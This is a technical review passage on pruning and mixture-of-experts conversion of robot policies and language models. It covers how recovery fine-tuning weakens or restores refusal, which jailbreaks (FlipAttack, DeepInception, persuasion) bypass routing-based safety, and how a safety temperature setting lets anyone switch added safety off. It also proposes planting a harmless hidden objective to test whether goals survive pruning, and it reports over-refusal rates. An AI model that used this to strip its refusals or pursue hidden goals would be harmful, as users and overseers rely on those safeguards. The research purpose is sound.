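The pruned NaVILA often walked into the wrong room. After pruning with Wanda, its average path grew from 11.7 to 17.6 metres, and it stopped 9.5 metres from its destination instead of 5.9. The robot could have had a new goal or simply lost its way. To tell which, we would need to know whether the wrong destinations had anything in common, which Jabbour and colleagues don't report.

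They restored much of the performance without training. For each layer, they took the difference between the dense and pruned weights and kept its largest components, in two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$. The layer then computes

$$h(x)=W_{\text{pruned}}\,x+A(B^{T}x)$$

With 500 components per layer, NaVILA reached 44% success and its paths returned to nearly their length before pruning. Average success at handling objects rose from 3.6% to 40.4% across two models. The correction contains only information from the original weights, so navigation failed because pruning had removed something that a compact addition could restore. It is still unclear whether that was skill, knowledge of the destination or both.

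How well a pruned agent performs depends largely on which parts a developer removes. In *PruneCheck*, Tran Thanh, Doan and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of connections inside a robot policy from 24 to one and measured 91.8% success over 500 episodes, compared with 93.0% before. When they used a standard importance score to choose which connection to keep, success on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 0%. Their method instead chooses by running the candidates from identical starting positions and comparing the outcomes.

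Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *SPAR* that good scores on familiar tasks can hide losses elsewhere. They narrowed the language model inside the robot policy π0.5 while training it on demonstrations. They then removed the unused rows and columns from its weight matrices, which left a smaller dense network, and trained it further. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. The table compares standard tasks with versions that change the camera, lighting, robot position, instructions or other conditions.

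| Network | Language-model parameters | Standard tasks | All changed conditions | Changed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.34 billion | 96.8% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Original, after reinforcement learning | 2.34 billion | 97.7% | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| Moderately pruned | 0.74 billion | 95.9% | 72.7% | 68.8% |
| Moderately pruned, after reinforcement learning | 0.74 billion | 97.8% | 78.2% | 76.1% |
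| Heavily pruned | 0.09 billion | 84.6% | 47.5% | 31.4% |
| Heavily pruned, after reinforcement learning | 0.09 billion | 93.5% | 56.8% | 37.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the moderately pruned policy matched the original on standard tasks but was 6 points behind under changed conditions. The heavily pruned one was only 4 points behind on standard tasks but 47 points behind when the instructions changed. A small language model may fail to understand new wording. Alternatively, the policy may have learned to do what a familiar scene usually calls for, regardless of the instruction. The reward for completing standard tasks doesn't penalize that shortcut when the scene alone is enough to identify the task.

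A record of what the robot did when it failed could distinguish between these explanations, which success rates alone can't do. If it skilfully completed a different, familiar task, it probably kept its skill and pursued the wrong goal, whereas fumbling with the right object would suggest that it probably lost skill. Zheng and colleagues also tested a less heavily pruned policy, without the reinforcement learning, on a real two-armed robot. The pruned policy completed 76 of 120 trials, compared with 85 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

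### A direct test of whether a goal survives

As of December 2026, no preprint seems to report testing a goal-misgeneralizing agent, or a language model with a planted hidden objective, before and after pruning or conversion to experts. Unpublished or informal experiments may exist. The parts needed for such a test are available.

CoinRun would be a good place to start, because researchers can train agents to seek either the coin or the end of the level. They could train several agents with the coin always at the end of the level and several with the coin placed at random. They would then prune each trained agent and run the original and pruned versions on the same new levels, with the coin far enough from the usual route that agents rarely hit it by accident.

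Langosco and colleagues already sort the outcomes in a useful way. An agent can take the coin, miss it and reach the end, or die or get stuck. If $c$ is the share of runs that take the coin and $e$ the share that reach the end without it, then

$$G=\frac{c}{c+e}$$

measures what the agent does when it gets to either place. The following made-up results show why a coin score is not enough.

| Agent | Takes the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck | $G$ |
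|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 90% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Pruned, lost skill | 54% | 3% | 43% | 95% |
| Pruned, changed goal | 54% | 41% | 5% | 57% |

Both pruned agents take the coin equally often, but only one has started to prefer the end of the level. $G$ could still be misleading if the coin is harder to reach than the end, because an agent that fails at a difficult jump may give up and run on. Some levels should therefore have equally hard routes to both, and researchers should also test the agent on the obstacles alone.

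An agent that ignores the coin doesn't necessarily have another goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses its title term only for failures where observers can attribute a goal to the model. For a pruned agent, researchers could infer a goal from its choices on half of the levels and check whether that goal predicts its choices on the rest.

Researchers could test the effect of calibration data by pruning copies of the same coin-seeking agent with Wanda, calibrating some on levels with the coin at the end and others on levels with the coin elsewhere. If only the first group started running past the coin, the calibration data would have determined which goal survived. It seems wise to try several masks at each sparsity level to see how much the result depends on chance, given how widely the panda preference varied between shuffles.

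Converting a network to experts by exact copying leaves its output unchanged, as Liew and colleagues note. If the agent's goal seemed to change immediately after conversion, the conversion or the measurement would have to contain an error. Any later change would come from further training, and researchers could compare it with the change in a dense copy trained on the same levels.

Researchers could examine pruning's effects inside the network more closely in a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. In training, the agent always found cheese in the top-right corner. It goes to the cheese in some new mazes and to the corner in others. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies several internal channels that track the cheese and finds that the network represents its goals redundantly. Light pruning might therefore destroy some of these channels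 without changing where the agent goes. Sumanathilaka warns that such hidden damage may appear only when the inputs change or someone fine-tunes the network, so the test should include both changed inputs and fine-tuning.

For a language model, researchers could plant a harmless objective, such as getting people to travel by train. They would train it into the model through several kinds of task, such as planning trips and comparing prices, and test it on other kinds, such as writing company policy or booking through software tools. A control model would learn the same tasks without the objective. After converting both models, researchers could calculate $R$ on the unfamiliar tasks and separately measure the skills those tasks require. Some tasks should rule out the obvious way of promoting trains, so that a memorized phrase fails and the model must look for another way to succeed.

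## Fine-tuning after conversion

Developers often train a converted network further, either to recover what the conversion damaged or to adapt the network to a new task. Recovery succeeds if the network becomes more like the original, whereas successful adaptation may make it less like the original. Xiao, Ansell and colleagues (2025) test the two separately in *Leave it to the Specialist*. They train pruned models on 30,000 random samples of web text for recovery, and on questions like those in the tests for adaptation. Either kind of training can also change the network's dispositions, even if the training data is unrelated to them.

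### Why ordinary training fills in the zeros

Training moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. For a layer $y=Wx$, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=e_i\,x_j$$

where $e_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to output $i$. The weight itself doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a pruned weight gets an update like any other. After one step, few zeros are left.

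Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper way to fine-tune, has a similar problem. It freezes $W$ and trains two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to $W$. That product rarely has zeros in the right places:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.1&-0.1\\0.2&2.8\end{pmatrix}$$

A developer can keep $A$ and $B$ separate from $W$, which preserves the zeros in $W$ but requires extra memory and arithmetic. Merging them into $W$ makes it dense again.

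The simplest remedy is to apply the pruning mask throughout training, so the layer computes with $M\odot(W+AB)$. In the example, this removes −0.1 and 0.2 and keeps 2.1 and 2.8. SQFT works this way, and SPP also keeps the mask fixed but uses a different adapter. *Sparsity-Aware Low-Rank Representation for Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that masks only the frozen weights. The method puts the largest components of the deleted weights into one low-rank adapter and learns the new task in another.

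A fixed mask can't correct a bad choice made during pruning. SEFT, the method from Xiao and colleagues, lets the mask change. It stores its updates as a list of positions and amounts. At regular intervals it drops the positions with the smallest amounts and adds the same number where the slope of the loss is steepest, including positions that pruning had set to zero. This leaves too many nonzero weights, so SEFT scores every weight $\theta_i$ by

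$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\,\theta_i\right|$$

and deletes the lowest-scoring ones until the network is as sparse as before. A weight of 0.1 with a slope of 2 scores 0.2 and outranks a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.1, which scores 0.05.

The table shows the results of recovery training on LLaMA-2-7B with 70% of its weights removed. Accuracy is the average over seven simple tests, on which guessing would score about 36%.

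| Training after pruning | Perplexity, pruned with Wanda | Accuracy, pruned with Wanda | Perplexity, pruned with SparseGPT | Accuracy, pruned with SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 34.8% | 27.3 | 41.5% |
| LoRA, merged and pruned again | 11.7 | 44.3% | 12.9 | 45.4% |
| SPP | 11.5 | 44.5% | 11.6 | 47.3% |
| SQFT | 11.9 | 44.7% | 11.7 | 47.1% |
| SEFT | 11.2 | 45.6% | 11.0 | 48.0% |

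Training with any of the methods gives most of the gain, and the choice of method adds one to three points. Even the best result is far below the dense model's accuracy of nearly 60% on similar tests.

Regrown connections don't explain all of SEFT's lead. To preserve a 2:4 pattern, SEFT can update only weights that are already nonzero. Even with this restriction, LLaMA-3-8B averaged 59.6% after fine-tuning with SEFT and 57.0% with SQFT.

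Because SEFT can change the mask, it could also harm dispositions such as refusal. If the training data contains no harmful requests, a weight that matters only for refusal will usually have a small gradient. SEFT would then be unlikely to restore the weight if the original pruning had removed it, and might delete it if it had survived. Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy and perplexity, which would not reveal this.

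### What comes back after deleting layers

Dhoka and colleagues followed six abilities through pruning and recovery in four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They deleted an eighth to a quarter of each model's blocks, choosing those that changed their input least. Function calling kept at most 5% of its original score in every model, and mathematics at most 7%. Structured output kept 4 to 49%, and instruction following 20 to 66%.

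The researchers generated training data for recovery by having each unpruned model answer six groups of prompts. Five groups covered the abilities other than knowledge, and the sixth was general. Where they could check answers automatically, they kept only successful ones, such as solutions with the right final number. In the basic recipe, they trained LoRA adapters on all remaining blocks, with an equal share of tokens from each group. The table shows retention averaged over three training runs.

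| Model | Function calling, pruned | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million tokens | Mathematics, pruned | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

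Function calling recovered quickly, though SmolLM2 lost some of that recovery with longer training. Mathematics improved slowly and was still improving when training ended. Llama's structured output score reached 1.49 times its original value after a million tokens of recovery training. The unpruned Llama had succeeded on only 32% of those prompts, so recovery training had taught the model a format it handled poorly before pruning.

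The choice of which parameters to train mattered as much as the data. Llama did about as well when its last three blocks were fully trained as when adapters were put on all blocks, but the other three models' average retention was 0.05 to 0.18 lower, with retention of each ability capped at 1. A trial run of 300,000 tokens for each option would have been enough to identify the better one every time.

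Dhoka and colleagues also tested whether planning the data mixture carefully helps. Their planner ran 21 short trials, estimated how quickly each ability recovers, and divided a million tokens accordingly. On Llama, it gave mathematics about 60% of the tokens, which raised mathematics retention from 0.38 to 0.54. On Qwen and SmolLM2, mathematics improved little in the short trials, so the planner gave it only 4 to 12% of the tokens, and retention ended slightly below that of the equal mixture. The trials used another 3.48 million tokens. When those tokens were added to the equal mixture, for the total of 4.48 million in the table, it matched or beat the planner on every model.

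The planner also had an unintended effect on refusal. Pruning had lowered the refusal rate for unsafe requests to between 29 and 51% in all four models. Training with an equal share of safety data restored Qwen's refusals but also its excessive caution, and it then refused 59% of harmless requests, compared with 51% before pruning. When the planner chose the data, it gave Qwen no safety examples, and the resulting model refused only 6% of harmless requests but also only 50% of unsafe ones, compared with 97% before pruning.

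The usual safety score barely reflects this change because it averages the refusal rate on unsafe requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones. The score is (97 + 49)/2 = 73% for the original Qwen and (50 + 94)/2 = 72% for the planned version, a retention of 0.99, although the planned version refuses about half as many unsafe requests. A mixture that divided the data in proportion to the damage, and so gave safety a small share, produced results between these two. That model refused 9% of harmless requests and, judging from its score, about two-thirds of unsafe ones.

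The recovery figures are probably inflated, because the training and test problems, though different, both came from GSM8K. Even training on such similar problems doesn't guarantee recovery. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports training all the weights of layer-pruned models on GSM8K solutions written by the original models. A Llama model's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. A Mistral model reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

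### The original as teacher

A converted network can learn from ordinary text or from the original network. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) compares both for models that read images. Learning from the original is distillation, and in its fullest form it minimizes

$$L=-\sum_v p(v)\,\log q(v)$$

at each token, where $p$ is the original's probability for token $v$ and $q$ the converted network's. The loss is lowest when $q=p$. Ordinary training uses the same formula but sets $p$ to 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others, so it pulls the network towards whatever the text contains. AST and CAST combine the two losses. Dhoka and colleagues used only the original's written answers, not its probabilities.

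Distillation from the original network trains the sparse one to recover whatever behaviour appears in the original's outputs on the chosen prompts, including faults such as Qwen's excessive caution. The loss does not constrain the sparse network on other kinds of prompt. If none of the training prompts is harmful, the sparse network gets no examples of the original refusing.

Pruned models are sometimes fine-tuned on the outputs of a model other than their own dense original. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained masked LoRA adapters on pruned reasoning models, using solutions generated by the dense 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. With 60% of the weights removed, this training raised accuracy on a programming test from 14.7% to 33.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.6% to 51.8% for the 14-billion-parameter one.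 Nguyen and colleagues point out that the smaller model's gain mixes recovery with new skill, because the solutions came from a stronger model. The larger model's gain is better evidence of recovery, since it was trained on solutions from its own dense original, which scores 73.2%.

Pruned models can recover some of their apparently lost ability without further training. Nguyen and colleagues pruned a 7-billion-parameter model to 60% sparsity and tested it on mathematics problems that the dense version had solved. It solved 77.8% of them, gave a wrong answer on 5.4%, and never finished on 16.8%. Of all its unfinished attempts, 41.4% already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through the text, after which the model repeated itself up to the length limit. The researchers took the average difference in activations between attempts that stopped and attempts that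 looped, and added it to the model's activations as it wrote. This raised the pruned 14-billion-parameter model's average over three tests from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% for the dense model, which suggests that failure to stop accounts for part of the damage but that most of the loss at this sparsity has other causes.

### How later training weakens or repairs refusal

Recovery training and adaptation mostly use harmless data, which can weaken refusal even in an unconverted network. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of dense Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training was fairly destructive. LoRA was much less destructive with 100 examples, giving a harmful share of 2.4%, but with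 5,000 examples the share reached 44.8%.

A small number of safety examples reversed the damage. Versions of Llama and Qwen with extra safety training had refused everything in the test before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought their harmful answers back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Accuracy on general tests mostly held steady, but those tests don't measure whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests.

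Guo and colleagues conclude that after harmless fine-tuning the model can still recognize harmful requests, but that this recognition is disconnected from its answer. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weak evidence, because those activations determine the next token almost by themselves, so copying them would have this effect wherever the fault lay. Stronger evidence comes from a simpler test, in which starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The phrase teaches the model nothing, so the model must have kept much of its ability to refuse.

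It is unclear whether so few examples would repair a pruned network. They might be enough if pruning only shifted the balance between refusing and complying, but if it deleted the weights used to recognize harm, the network would have to relearn part of the task.

In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) repair pruned models without training by restoring some of the deleted weights. They removed half the weights of six vision-language models with Wanda, which raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.8 to 15.4 percentage points. To find the attention heads that most affect the original model's response to harmful requests, their method switches off one head at a time. Within those heads, it restores deleted weights that score highly on examples of refusal and narrowly missed being kept for general usefulness.

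In Qwen2.5-VL, the method restored between 2 and 15 of every million deleted weights, depending on the pruning method. When the model had been pruned with Wanda, the repair reduced harmful answers from 14.5% to 11.0%. The original model's rate was 1.9%, so the repair recovered 27% of the lost safety. It recovered 34% after pruning with SparseGPT and 49% after pruning with SNIP. These are large effects for so few weights, but most of the lost safety was not recovered.

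With the 2:4 pattern, the repair recovered about 21% of the lost safety in both models tested. Restoring a weight in this pattern gives its group of four a third nonzero value, so the group no longer fits the GPU's sparse format and the restored weights must be handled separately.

A developer could also make a model's refusals more robust before converting it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually remove the neurons that matter most for safety during fine-tuning and use preference training to rebuild refusal in the rest of the network. This reduced the success rate of some attacks by up to 90% across four models. The attacks included deliberate pruning of safety neurons, so the method might also limit accidental damage from pruning for speed.

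### Safety training in a mixture of experts

In a mixture of experts, safety training can change what the experts do or which experts run. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary safety training relies heavily on routing, which they call an alignment shortcut. They trained OLMoE to refuse jailbreaks, updating all its weights, then forced it to use its original routing while reading the prompt. The table gives the share of harmless responses to three kinds of jailbreak.

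| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary safety training | The same, with original routing | RASA | RASA, with original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

With the original routing, the ordinarily trained model was still safer than before training, so its experts had changed somewhat. But much of its safety depended on the new routing. The routing changes were fairly small. The experts most associated with successful jailbreaks ran only 15 to 18% less often than before.

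RASA, the method from Liang and colleagues, trains the experts and the router in turn. It uses pairs of prompts in which the model refuses a plain harmful request but complies with a jailbreak version of it, and gives expert $e$ in layer $l$ the score

$$\Delta_{l,e}=P(\text{expert runs}\mid\text{jailbreak})-P(\text{expert runs}\mid\text{plain request})$$

It then freezes the router and trains only the high-scoring experts to refuse. Next, it freezes the experts and trains the router to treat jailbreaks more like plain requests. Two tests support the choice of experts. Restoring the trained experts' old weights lowered the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying the trained experts into the original model raised that model's share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%.

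After training with this method against all three jailbreaks, Qwen3-30B refused 24% of harmless requests that look harmful, up from 5%. Ordinary safety training produced refusal rates of 50 to 97%.

These models were mixtures of experts from the start, but the finding matters for anyone who later removes experts or runs fewer of them, because both changes alter which experts handle a token. If refusal depends on sending jailbreaks to certain experts, deleting those experts could send the tokens back to experts that still comply. This risk is plausible but not yet shown, because Liang and colleagues tested a change of routing, not the removal of experts.

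In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) use upcycling to add experts for safety. They train a simple classifier on each layer's activations, pick the layers that best separate harmful from harmless requests, and copy the feed-forward part of those layers several times. The original part stays frozen as a general expert. In the first stage of training, they train the copies and the router on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, and the router can't choose the general expert. In the second stage, they train only the router, on the same requests plus 915 harmless ones, so that it learns when to use each expert.

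| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers to jailbreaks | Answers to harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2% | 93.6% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.6% | 90.8% | 53.1% |
| Upcycled, one training stage | 74.0% | 93.6% | 59.1% |
| Upcycled, two training stages | 90.8% | 94.0% | 60.4% |

Extra experts trained in a single stage did no better against jailbreaks than ordinary fine-tuning, so the two-stage training seems to matter more than the added parameters. The safety figures are lenient, because an answer counts as unsafe only if a judge gives it the worst of five ratings. On Qwen2.5-7B the gain had a clearer downside, since the score for answering harmless requests fell from 96.4% to 82.0%.

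An operator can shift the balance without retraining by changing a setting called the safety temperature, which favours the general expert at 0 and the safety experts at 1. The conversion keeps the original layers, so if the router gives the general expert all the weight, each layer computes exactly what it did before. But refusal depends on the router by design, which is the weakness Liang and colleagues tried to remove. Anyone who controls the setting or the weights can switch off the added safety.

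### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transmit traits that never appear in the training text. Masud and Shefa, for example, used number sequences to give a student model a preference for pandas. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect with a teacher model that preferred owls, and called it subliminal learning. They found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights, which suggested that teacher and student must share a starting point.

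In 2026 two groups reached different conclusions about this. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute the effect to a single direction in the activations. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations along this direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns to reproduce those numbers by acquiring nearly the same shift, which also gives it the preference. Undoing the shift in trained students removed more than half of the preference. In their account, the effect doesn't cross between models because each model represents concepts by different directions. As evidence, they show that steering a model along its own direction helps it predict its own numbers but not reliably those of another model, though this test doesn't train a student on another model's numbers.

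Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained such students using small models without instruction tuning. They varied the models' starting weights, training data, size and design. The table shows how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and how much those students' preference rose.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
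|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance can't explain the weaker transfer, so a shared starting point is not necessary. With different starting weights and data order, 5,010 students exceeded every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. A shared starting point made transfer much stronger among Pythia models that learned from written numbers, but not among OLMo models, where pairs with the same starting weights but different training text did no better than pairs that differed in both. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after very long training, which also damaged the students'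 language.

For Pythia models, too, sharing starting weights mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. The students wrote ordinary text that never mentioned the animal, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. The preference transferred between models with different starting weights and training data, with no consistent advantage for identical models. Removing the animals' names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer, which means that much of it came from the small probabilities the teacher gave those words.

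A pruned network that learns from its original starts with many of the teacher's weights. Recovery training might therefore restore dispositions that its prompts don't cover, which would partly address the worry about training without harmful requests. It might also restore faults, or add another model's traits if the teacher isn't the original. None of the students in these experiments was a converted network, so the results don't show that any of this happens. Pruning might also make a network worse at learning such traits. Tang and colleagues found that models from very early in pre-training acquired almost no preference, even from teachers that passed it on easily to more fully trained students.

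### Converting before or after alignment training

A developer who controls the whole training process can convert the network before teaching it how to respond to users. DeepSeek did this with V3.2, switching it to sparse attention before alignment training. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the compute budget for training after the conversion was more than 10% of that for pre-training, and a single stage of reinforcement learning covered reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences.

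When fine-tuning follows conversion, the developer instils dispositions in the same sparse network that users will get. No later conversion can damage them, and training can correct for errors that sparsity causes. Similarly, during reinforcement learning, DeepSeek routes each token to the same experts in the training step as when the model wrote the answer, which it found crucial for stable training.

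However, converting a model before fine-tuning it creates new dispositions instead of preserving the dense model's, and the two sets may differ even if the data and methods are the same. V3.2-Exp and its dense-attention predecessor received similar user ratings, but this is weak evidence about refusal. The comparison also doesn't test whether it is better to convert before or after fine-tuning.

Most people who convert a network can't choose this order, because they start from a finished model and don't have its alignment data. They risk damaging the model during conversion and again during recovery training on harmless text. Results from Dhoka and colleagues suggest that it helps to include harmful requests, answered by the original model, in the recovery data. This restored refusals in Qwen with few drawbacks, but only for requests similar to those in the test, and only to the original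 model's level.

To find out whether conversion should come before or after alignment training, a developer could apply the same conversion and the same alignment training to copies of one base model in both orders. Both models would need recovery training on the same amount of text, and the developer should count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

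## How to test a converted model

Someone who converts a model usually still has the original, so they can give both networks the same inputs and compare the outputs one by one. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the prompts, the sampling settings and the program that scores the answers. The scoring method alone can affect the measured result more than the conversion does. Singh rescored the same text with a different rule for finding the final answer, and the model's measured accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The full outputs are therefore worth saving, so that both networks can be scored again in the same way.

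### Noise, then flips, then averages

Before comparing the two networks, a tester should run the original twice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) did this in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 25,000 questions. Repeating the same command flipped 1.3% of the verdicts between right and wrong. Using different serving software, one GPU instead of eight, or an older type of GPU flipped 2.4 to 2.8%, although in theory none of these changes affects the output. If a converted network flips 3% of verdicts on the same test, most of those flips could be noise. The noise can be larger for models that write out long reasoning. Kübler and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues, who found that such changes moved these models' accuracy by up to 9%.

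The next step is to count the flips in each direction. The total shows how much the answers changed, and the difference between the two counts shows whether they got worse. Two quantized versions of the Llama model had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first lost no accuracy and the second lost 0.8 points. Kübler and colleagues also tested a 2:4 version of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers had pruned and then trained by distillation. About 11.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 9.2% from wrong to right, so 21% flipped but accuracy fell by only 2.6 points.

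Only then does it make sense to compare averages, because the flips determine how far a difference in averages can be trusted.

### McNemar's test and the equivalence margin

McNemar's test checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. It ignores every question on which the two networks are both right or both wrong. If the conversion did no harm on average, each remaining flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the p-value is the probability of getting at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses:

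$$p=\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

A large p-value doesn't show that the networks are equally good, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. To show that any loss is small, a developer has to choose an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would accept. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the loss lies entirely within that margin. For $N$ questions, the interval is approximately

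$$\frac{b-c}{N}\pm1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/N}}{N}$$

Here are invented counts for a small test and one four times as large, with the same proportions:

| | 1,000 questions | 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 2,560 |
| Right before, wrong after ($b$) | 60 | 240 |
| Wrong before, right after ($c$) | 50 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 250 | 1,000 |
| Loss of accuracy | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
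| McNemar's p-value | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 90% interval for the loss | −0.7 to 2.7 points | 0.1 to 1.9 points |

Suppose the margin is two points. In the small test, the loss is not statistically significant, but the true loss could be as high as 2.7 points, so the developer can't call the networks equivalent. In the large test, the loss is statistically significant but within the margin, so whether to ship the converted network depends on whether two points was a sensible margin.

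The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate $f$ and the margin $m$. If there is no true difference, a test has an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when

$$N\approx\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2f}{m^2}\approx\frac{8.6\,f}{m^2}$$

With a flip rate of 12% and a margin of two points, the test needs about 2,600 questions. Singh gets 1,855 for the same case by using 0.842 in place of 1.282, which ignores that a result can fall outside the margin on either side. With 1,855 questions, the chance of success is about 60%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions. If the true loss is one point, confirming that it is below two points takes nearly three times as many questions as when there is no loss.

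Many of the questions in a large benchmark add nothing to McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. On 5,604 of the 12,032 questions, it was right every time or wrong every time. Removing these questions nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86 to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions produced. This is a good way to save money on accuracy tests, but it is risky for refusal tests because it would remove requests that the original always refused, and the tester needs to know whether the converted network answers them.

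### What to test beyond accuracy

The same paired comparison works for any behaviour that a judge can sort into categories. A refusal test should include plain harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and harmless requests, with each type counted separately. The judge also needs a category for incoherent text.

Open-ended answers can reveal problems that short tests miss. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) reports that several quantized models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions. But when users asked for advice on matters such as late rent or a partner's behaviour, 24 to 27% of the answers contained unprompted stereotypes, and this happened in all eight languages tested. Ferrara concedes that it is uncertain whether heavier compression makes a model more biased, because the result depends on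 which model judges the answers. The findings are better evidence that short tests miss such answers than that compression causes them.

The test also needs long tasks and several languages, because short answers in English can hide damage to the model's performance on long tasks or in other languages. Some test inputs should differ from the calibration data. If the calibration text was English web pages, these could be program code, conversations or records of software tool use. For an agent, they should include situations where two possible goals lead to different choices, such as levels where the coin is not at the end.

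A harmless conversion has a 26% chance of failing at least one of six independent tests at the 5% level. Pooling all the results avoids this problem but can hide damage to a single ability. Kübler and colleagues therefore also check whether the largest drop on any one test, relative to its expected noise, is larger than chance would produce across the same number of tests. An 8-bit version of their Llama model showed no significant loss in the pooled results (p = 0.21), but its largest single drop was significant (p = 0.014).

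### How many trials rare failures need

Suppose a converted network answers $n$ harmful requests and refuses them all. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1%. If users send a million requests like those tested, a rate just below that limit would mean almost 10,000 harmful answers. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

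The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten rewordings of one request give less evidence than ten different requests, and a test in English doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be in Swahili. Perfect scores from both networks don't show that they are equally safe, because a network that fails on average once in 500 requests has a 55% chance of getting through 300 without a failure.

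Testers can get more information from each trial by measuring probabilities. Suppose the original network gives a refusal phrase a 99.9% probability at the start of its answer, and the converted network gives it 90%. If both always pick the most likely opening, both will refuse, so counting refusals would show no change even though the converted network is much closer to complying. Measuring probabilities this way helps only where the first few tokens decide the outcome, as they often do for refusal.

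### The tested build and the shipped build

Published claims that a compressed model matches its original rarely meet these standards. Singh examined 16 of them, from research papers, official model cards and vendors' documentation. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the individual answers from the tests it relied on. Ten gave no number, only words such as "negligible". The claims may still be true, but readers can't check them. Singh asks developers to state a margin, run the paired test, report flips alongside the change in accuracy, say how many questions the test needed, and release every answer.

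Ferrara also points out that developers often evaluate a model at full precision and then give users a compressed build without testing it again. The article concerns quantization, but the argument applies at least as well to pruning, which usually changes a model more. Ferrara wants evaluations to name the configuration that people will use. The advertised number of bits is not enough, because in the cases Ferrara examined it was off by a factor of 3 to 14 as a measure of how heavily a build had been compressed.

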